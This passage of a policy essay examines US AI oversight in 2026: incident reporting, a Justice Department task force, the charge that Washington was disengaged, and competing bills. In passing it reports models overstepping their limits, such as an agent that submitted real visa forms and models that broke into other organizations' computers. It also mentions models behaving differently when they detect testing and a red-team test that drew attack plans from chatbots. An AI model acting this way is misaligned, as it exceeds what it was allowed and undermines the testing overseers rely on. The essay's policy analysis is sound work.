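The visa applications were none of these. The form was open to anyone, nobody outside Anthropic had broken in, and no user had tricked the model. They would have to count as "other issues", the category which causes most of the difficulty. If companies immediately sent Michael all the tens of thousands of incidents that MacCarthy and Beier mention, his staff could easily miss an urgent one. If each company sent only those it thought serious, Anthropic might have left out the visa forms, since it considers their impact minimal.

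The October statement tells companies to report "immediately" but does not set a number of hours or say whether the time runs from the incident or its discovery. It is also unclear whom companies should notify first. Anthropic told the State Department a day before it told the Force, which seems sensible because the department could check its own records. Sending all reports to one office in Washington would make it easier to spot a pattern across several companies, but the victim usually needs to know first.

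The Force's leaders say companies must report incidents, but they have cited no federal statute that requires it. Refusing to use Michael's system would not by itself break the law, though a company that refused would risk angering the administration and losing contracts.

### What a statute would add

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have proposed a bill to make reporting mandatory. The duty to report would then come from the law rather than from the officials running the Force. It would outlast the Force, whose 120 days end in February, and would apply equally to companies the White House likes and those it doesn't.

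The value of any mandatory reporting system depends on how it defines an incident, as California's law shows. Since January 2026, frontier developers there have had to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law mainly covers catastrophic harm, loss of control or model theft that causes death or injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its own developer. The visa applications almost certainly would not have qualified. Even if they had, Anthropic might have met the 15-day deadline, because it found the incidents in late September and reported them by 9 October.

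Michael's voluntary system could therefore collect more reports than a narrow statute. It could also change its categories the same week that models start misbehaving in a new way. A combination of the two might work better than either alone, with a legal duty to report serious incidents quickly, a penalty for hiding them, and a confidential channel for near misses. Congress would have to create the duty and the penalty, but Michael could set up much of the confidential channel before February.

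### Failures that happen before release

On 7 October, two days before the visa applications became public, MacCarthy and Beier published an argument for regulating AI development, which pre-release review does not cover. They quote Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, who wants safeguards to cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

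They write that the models in the recent incidents had not been released, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the model in the Philadelphia case, had been on sale since October 2025. It caused trouble in July because of the task Anthropic gave it and the access it had. This arguably strengthens their main point, because even a perfect review before launch would not have covered an experiment that Anthropic ran nine months later. The June framework applies to state-of-the-art systems, so it probably would not have covered Haiku 4.5 anyway.

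MacCarthy and Beier propose that policymakers oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, somewhat like the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A protocol might say when a test may use the live internet, what the model may do there and who must monitor it. They concede that no sandbox (a sealed environment for testing) is perfect, and that a sufficiently powerful model might escape from the best one available. Protocols would also slow research, including research meant to make models safer. But the visa and Philadelphia incidents did not require a sophisticated escape. An instruction not to submit forms on real websites, and an alarm when a model tried, could well have prevented both.

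Michael's system covers the development stage, because a company can report an incident at any point in a model's life, but only after something has gone wrong. The reports would be most useful if someone used them to write better rules for the next experiment, but the Force has no power to make companies follow such rules.

### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. Its name is confusingly close to the Force's, but this unit can take people to court. According to Dille, it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

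The Super Intelligence Force mainly targets people who misuse AI. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists foreign states, criminal gangs, and people or firms that use AI for fraud. *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026) quotes the unit's task as keeping AI from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". No such bad actor was involved in the visa case, where the model did something that neither its developer nor any criminal had asked for.

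The unit also reaches developers, though less directly. Weiss said in November that the department would push companies to keep tight controls so that their AI works as planned. On 3 December, the day the White House set deadlines for the Accord, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programs at companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". A compliance program is a company's internal system for preventing and catching violations of the law. Prosecutors consider its quality when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek.

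Weiss said companies should "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". The first two measures would have helped Anthropic, whose instructions in Philadelphia were too loose and whose monitoring missed the tip for two months. Developers now have a somewhat stronger reason to follow this advice, because good controls could later keep them from being charged. But such guidance matters only once prosecutors have a possible crime to investigate, and a model's unintended act may not be a crime.

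In a memo of 13 October, four days after the Force's warning, Attorney General Todd Blanche had the unit absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, which challenges state AI laws in court. The officials who want AI companies to control their models better could therefore also ask a judge to strike down California's reporting rules.

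## The dispute over whether Washington had been disengaged

Throughout 2026, critics accused Washington of leaving AI to the companies that build it. The accusation fits poorly with the June export controls, with which the Commerce Department took two models off the market in an afternoon. But some critics mean that Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, while others mean that companies face no punishment when their models cause trouble, or that the people in charge were not paying attention. The first of these claims is much better supported than the last.

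### Kornbluh's charge of impunity

Karen Kornbluh, an ambassador under President Obama, made one of the bluntest accusations on 30 November. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, she wrote that "the Administration promises impunity" and had done so from the start (Kornbluh, 2026).

Some of her evidence is about Trump himself, who had recently said that a pardon for Jensen Huang of Nvidia was "always an option". A president who talks publicly about pardoning an executive weakens the threat of prosecution, whatever he does later. Trump did threaten on 28 November to use a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but only to force people to call AI "Super Intelligence".

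Her other examples are weaker evidence about the administration. Anthropic warned in its filing for a share sale that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify", and could still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But securities regulators check whether a company tells investors about its risks, not whether the business is too dangerous to run. Anthropic did what securities law requires, so the example shows a gap in the law more than a favor from Trump.

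Kornbluh also compares the testing center's budget of about $10 million with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends overseeing drugs. The FDA oversees thousands of products, and drug companies pay much of the cost through fees, so nobody should expect equal budgets. But a gap of about 200 to 1 is hard to defend if the administration believes what it wrote in 2025 about weapons risks.

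She does not mention the June export controls, which are the clearest evidence against her. She does cite a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Its staff posed as attackers and got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to produce usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid. Each plan took them less than 12 hours. The results are alarming, but the test also shows that one part of Washington was examining the products closely.

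### No law

The claim that Washington has no law for frontier AI safety is correct. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press story from mid-September, reported that the industry was urgently warning of harm while neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called a consensus on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress could plausibly take only one action before the elections, a "relatively toothless" measure on AI's electricity costs.

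Trump is only partly to blame. Congress passed no such law under Biden either, which is one reason Biden relied on an executive order. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which left the states free to act but added no federal protection.

Without a new statute, officials have to apply laws that Congress wrote for other purposes and other industries. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that decades of this practice have created a problem similar to "technical debt" in software. Programmers who take shortcuts to finish on time save effort at first, but each shortcut makes the next change harder, until they have to stop and rebuild. Ramzanali and Lenhart trace the problem beyond AI models to related markets, such as cloud computing, search engines and app stores,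 which Congress also left largely unregulated.

The comparison fits both parties' records. Biden based his reporting rule on a law from the Korean War, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based his letter to Anthropic on export rules that fit an online service badly. Using existing rules let Lutnick act the same day in June, but nobody knew whether the action was legal, and the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

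### No enforcement

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days in June when two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide because of the government. Few regulators in any industry have acted so drastically against a leading product. Constantin (2026), citing Politico in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were furious and called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

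So there was some enforcement. But enforcement usually means holding a company to a rule it could have read beforehand, and in June there was no such rule. Officials also had no penalty milder than cutting off every foreign user. A car company with a faulty airbag may have to notify owners, repair the part or pay a fine, and regulators can choose the remedy that fits the fault. Officials who worried about Fable 5 could ask for cooperation, but they had no published way to demand a repair within ten days or to restrict one risky feature.

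This explains how people who disagree about regulation can be unhappy with the same record. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, said in August that the country was "in the worst of all worlds". According to R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy to fight the threat of Chinese AI* (2026), he blamed arbitrary, ad hoc governance and a dysfunctional Congress. Kornbluh wants many more rules than Thierer does, but she also objects to a system that leaves companies unsure how they will be treated and gives the public no assurance that the government will act.

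The Accord did not fill this gap because, as Görgen points out, it gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may do more, since the commission can go to court. If the investigation ends in a published order, other developers will at least learn what the commission considers unfair. Until then, critics can accurately say that federal enforcement was severe in one case and otherwise hard to see.

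### No attention

The administration was paying attention well before the Force existed. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. It attributed the change to models like Anthropic's Mythos, which find security flaws very quickly, and said no administration could safely ignore such models.

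By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The story appeared three days after Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. His public contempt for the subject was therefore a poor indicator of how his staff spent their time.

Disagreement caused much of the delay. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a "knife fight" in the weeks after Mythos appeared, as the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and allies of the industry all tried to control AI policy. Trump scrapped an order at the last minute, and announcements about the testing center's work disappeared from its parent agency's website. Later directives did not fully settle the matter. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*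 treats the June order and the national security memorandum as a turn toward caution by an administration still struggling to form a clear policy.

Officials also drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organization for companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the draft circulated inside the administration for weeks before stalling. The draft shows that the government was not ignoring AI, but a company outside the White House could not have known that from a stalled order.

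Officials also spent a lot of time removing rules, the opposite of what critics wanted. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists a request for businesses to name federal rules that hinder AI, the order against state laws, and the team that the Justice Department created in January 2026 to challenge those laws. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) reported that Trump also stressed self-regulation over government rules on the day of the Accord. Deliberately leaving an industry alone may be a mistake, but it is a policy, so "disengaged" is inaccurate.

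The word "disengaged" fits parts of Congress better. Oliphant (2026) wrote in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* that new models had arrived so quickly that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on. That is a guess about several hundred people, some of whom know the subject well. Still, the members who questioned Lutnick in June or wrote bills in the autumn were a small minority.

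### Kupor's reply

In the October interview with Curi, Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, rejected the suggestion that the administration was asleep at the wheel. That phrase and the warning that rigid legislation could become obsolete at once are Curi's wording. Kupor himself said the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory system on it that had unintended consequences. He also said the government had an obligation to take people's anxieties seriously.

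He has a point about technical rules. Biden's computing threshold was bound to go out of date, and a law that specified today's tests would probably miss any new dangerous capability that appears in 2028.

But some rules don't depend on the state of the technology. A duty to keep complete logs of what a test model does, or to tell the truth to government testers, would be as useful in five years as now. And Congress can have an agency update the other rules, as it does for pesticides and aircraft.

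The Supreme Court has made this kind of law harder to write, which is a problem for Kupor's opponents. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. If Congress tells an agency only to ensure that AI is "safe", companies can ask a court to decide what the word means. Legislators therefore have to be more specific, and specific language becomes outdated sooner. Kornbluh mentions the ruling as a reason old methods of regulation will not work, and it supports Kupor's caution better than the arguments he gave Curi.

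His warning about unintended consequences applies to improvised action too, since Lutnick's letter about foreign users ended up cutting off Americans as well.

### Too fast, too divided or too powerful

Other skeptics doubt that Washington could regulate AI even if it wanted to. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, argues that the technology is developing too fast for the people building it to understand, let alone lawmakers. If so, a law that required officials to understand every model would fail, but regulators often put the burden on the company instead. A drug company, for example, has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. Under the same approach, developers' failure to understand a model would be a reason to delay its release. A major drawback is that this could keep all new frontier models off the market if nobody knows how to prove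 that they are safe, which may be true today.

Peter Laffin of the conservative Washington Examiner has a more unusual objection. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality that America no longer has. He thinks the realistic path is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small".

He is probably right about some questions. Americans disagree deeply about what a chatbot should tell a teenager about sex or religion, and candidates would use a federal rule on that against each other in the next election. But people with very different moralities can agree that a model should not help anyone release a virus or break into a hospital's computers. In the September AP-NORC poll, a large majority also thought it important for the government to keep AI under human control. Prayer gives a developer no reason to test its alarms,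 and there is enough agreement to start with the worst dangers, though it leaves plenty to argue about, including cost.

Nearly every argument for holding back on regulation involves China. But Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, calls stronger regulation urgent in GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026), while accepting that the race with China makes slowing down harder. These positions are compatible because many rules, such as requiring a weekly check that an alarm works, would take developers little time.

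Other critics fear that the government is doing too much. They object mostly to the export controls, since the Force has no power to hold back a product. The executives in Constantin's article were complaining three months before Trump announced the Force. Steven Cash of The Steady State, a group of former national security officials, has a broader worry. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern AI. The Force does report directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and no statute limits how he uses its advice. A law that set out who may restrict a model, and on what grounds, would address both Cash's concern and the executives' complaints.

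### Rubio in Athens and Trump in China

Both sides can cite official statements. In early October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio appeared to accept a broad duty to act. IANS's *US forms high-level task force to regulate AI superintelligence* (2026) summarized him as acknowledging serious risks that governments must address.

The word "must" was the news agency's, not Rubio's. At a press conference in Athens with the Greek foreign minister, someone asked Rubio about the government's responsibility to stop AI laboratories from building systems that could threaten humanity. "The US government has set up a process," he replied, referring to the Force. He asked how the country could benefit from the technology and how it could "mitigate or prevent the dangers of it." He said policymakers had to understand both the benefits and the dangers before deciding what role regulation should play.

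Rubio treated the dangers as real, which Trump had refused to do three weeks earlier, but he left open whether the response would include any rules. The agency's headline, which has the Force regulating superintelligence, goes well beyond his statement that the Force would examine possible regulatory measures. According to the White House, the Force's members discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting a week later.

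Trump seemed to contradict him in November. According to Kornbluh, Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. He was probably there for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported similar remarks on 19 November.

Kornbluh presents the three words as a promise to American companies. They may also have been a message to other governments. In February Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a summit in New Delhi that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI" and that AI should not be subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)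 presented that rejection as a defense of each country's sovereignty. If Trump was repeating this position in Shenzhen, he was rejecting international governance, and a domestic testing law would be a separate question. But his warning about rules that would stifle the industry sounds broader, and he has said much the same at home.

He cannot have meant "anything" literally, because days before the Business Standard report, his administration had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips. The administration is willing to control who can use American technology but objects to other people controlling Americans.

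Trump matters more than Rubio, who does not run AI policy. But Trump's statements have been a poor guide to his actions. Gold (2026) reported on 25 September, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, sounded more concerned. Four days later Trump signed the Accord. Both men's remarks also suited their audiences. Rubio was standing beside an ally who had just said yes to regulation, and Trump was in the country he most wants to beat.

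### The bills in Congress

Kornbluh lists several proposals that would impose legal duties on frontier developers. Not all are finished bills, and Senator Mark Kelly calls his a framework.

| Sponsors | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI |
| Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models |
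| Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Have testers assigned by the government check models, and make developers liable for foreseeable injuries |
| Sen. Mark Kelly (Democrat) | Have expert agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires |

Under the June order, a company could sell a model without showing it to anyone, even if the model could coach a novice through making a dangerous virus, because the hacking benchmark would not detect that ability.

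Under the Beyer-Jacobs bill, a tester would have to examine the model before the company released it or used it widely internally. The government would assign the tester, so the company could not pick a friendly one. This addresses the main weakness of the Accord, which lets each company choose its auditor. The rule on internal use would also cover models like the ones that broke into other organizations' computers in the summer, before any customer had them. If the virus model later hurt someone in a way the company could reasonably have foreseen, the company would be liable, with steeper penalties for a willful violation.

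Kelly's framework would start by giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Biologists already use a similar system. A laboratory that handles a deadly airborne germ needs sealed rooms and filtered air, while one that handles harmless bacteria needs only basic equipment, such as a sink. The virus model would presumably belong at a high level and need strong protections against theft and misuse. Danger is harder to measure in an AI model than in a germ, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

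The Lieu-Moran bill would let the company shut the model down once something went wrong, but it would not prevent the release. The shutdown would work only on computers the company controls, so it would not stop a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download.

The Sanders-Casar proposal is about how the company built the model. The bill the two introduced in September went much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, his priority for the next Congress. Even the narrower ban will be hard to define. Kornbluh cites a finding by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI does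 more of the work. Legislators would have to decide how much of that work AI may do, and a company could get around the limit by keeping a person nominally in charge of each step.

Anthropic has been circulating a draft of its own. According to Politico's account, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Merchant calls the idea that this is a serious safety law "a bad joke".

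The threshold is high. None of the summer's break-ins, as the companies described them, came close to it, and officials would struggle to show that a danger is "imminent" before anyone has used the model. Yet the draft would give the government a clear legal power to stop a release, which no federal law now does. It might also protect Anthropic from another letter like Lutnick's, if Congress made this the only ground for blocking a model. A month earlier, Timothy Noah had warned about such drafts in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026). He called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

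### An agency that can survive the president

Ramzanali, Lenhart and Kornbluh all want Congress to create a new expert agency. Kornbluh takes her model from Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, who has proposed something like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That commission licenses power plants and can shut them down.

Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has now allowed presidents to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. Trump could therefore appoint a director of a new agency who would do nothing, or fire one for doing too much. The nuclear regulator did not have this problem when Congress created it.

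Kornbluh would write the law so that inaction has consequences. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency deadlines for setting treatment standards, and if the agency missed them, a ban on burying the untreated waste would take effect automatically. Companies that might have lobbied for delay then wanted the standards on time. An AI law could, for example, bar developers from releasing a model above a certain hazard level until the responsible agency has published its safeguards. She would also let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce the rules, so that enforcement would not depend on Washington alone.

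These devices are clever, but they make a law much harder to pass. If the agency ran late, members of Congress who worry about China would see the automatic ban as helping Beijing.

### After the November elections

Before the elections, the ban proposed in September served mainly to state a position. Forkast reported that it had no cosponsors and called it a legislative marker. It also had little time to pass, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and any bill that has not passed by then has to be reintroduced.

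Democrats did very well in the November midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, says many people called the result a "blue tidal wave" in both federal and state elections. A month earlier, Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* (2026) had argued that the president's wish to unleash AI was running into political reality.

A wave of this kind makes hearings likely but laws only somewhat more likely. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes. The Lieu-Moran and Beyer-Jacobs bills have a better chance because each already has a Republican sponsor. The Sanders-Casar ban has the worst chance because Trump and the Republican leaders oppose even a slowdown.

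A deal is imaginable because only a statute can give Trump the single national standard he has sought since 2025, and Democrats could demand real safety duties in exchange for overriding some state laws. Such a deal could fail over how much power states keep. The Beyer-Jacobs bill would set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which is what the White House wants to stop. Democrats have less reason to compromise on this after winning more state offices.

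Oversight is easier, because committees can call witnesses and demand documents without the president's signature. WilmerHale expects more of it in the coming year and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Such inquiries could give the Accord some of the force its text lacks. An executive could go to prison for knowingly telling a committee that the company's audits found nothing serious when they had. WilmerHale's advice may also persuade companies to promise less.
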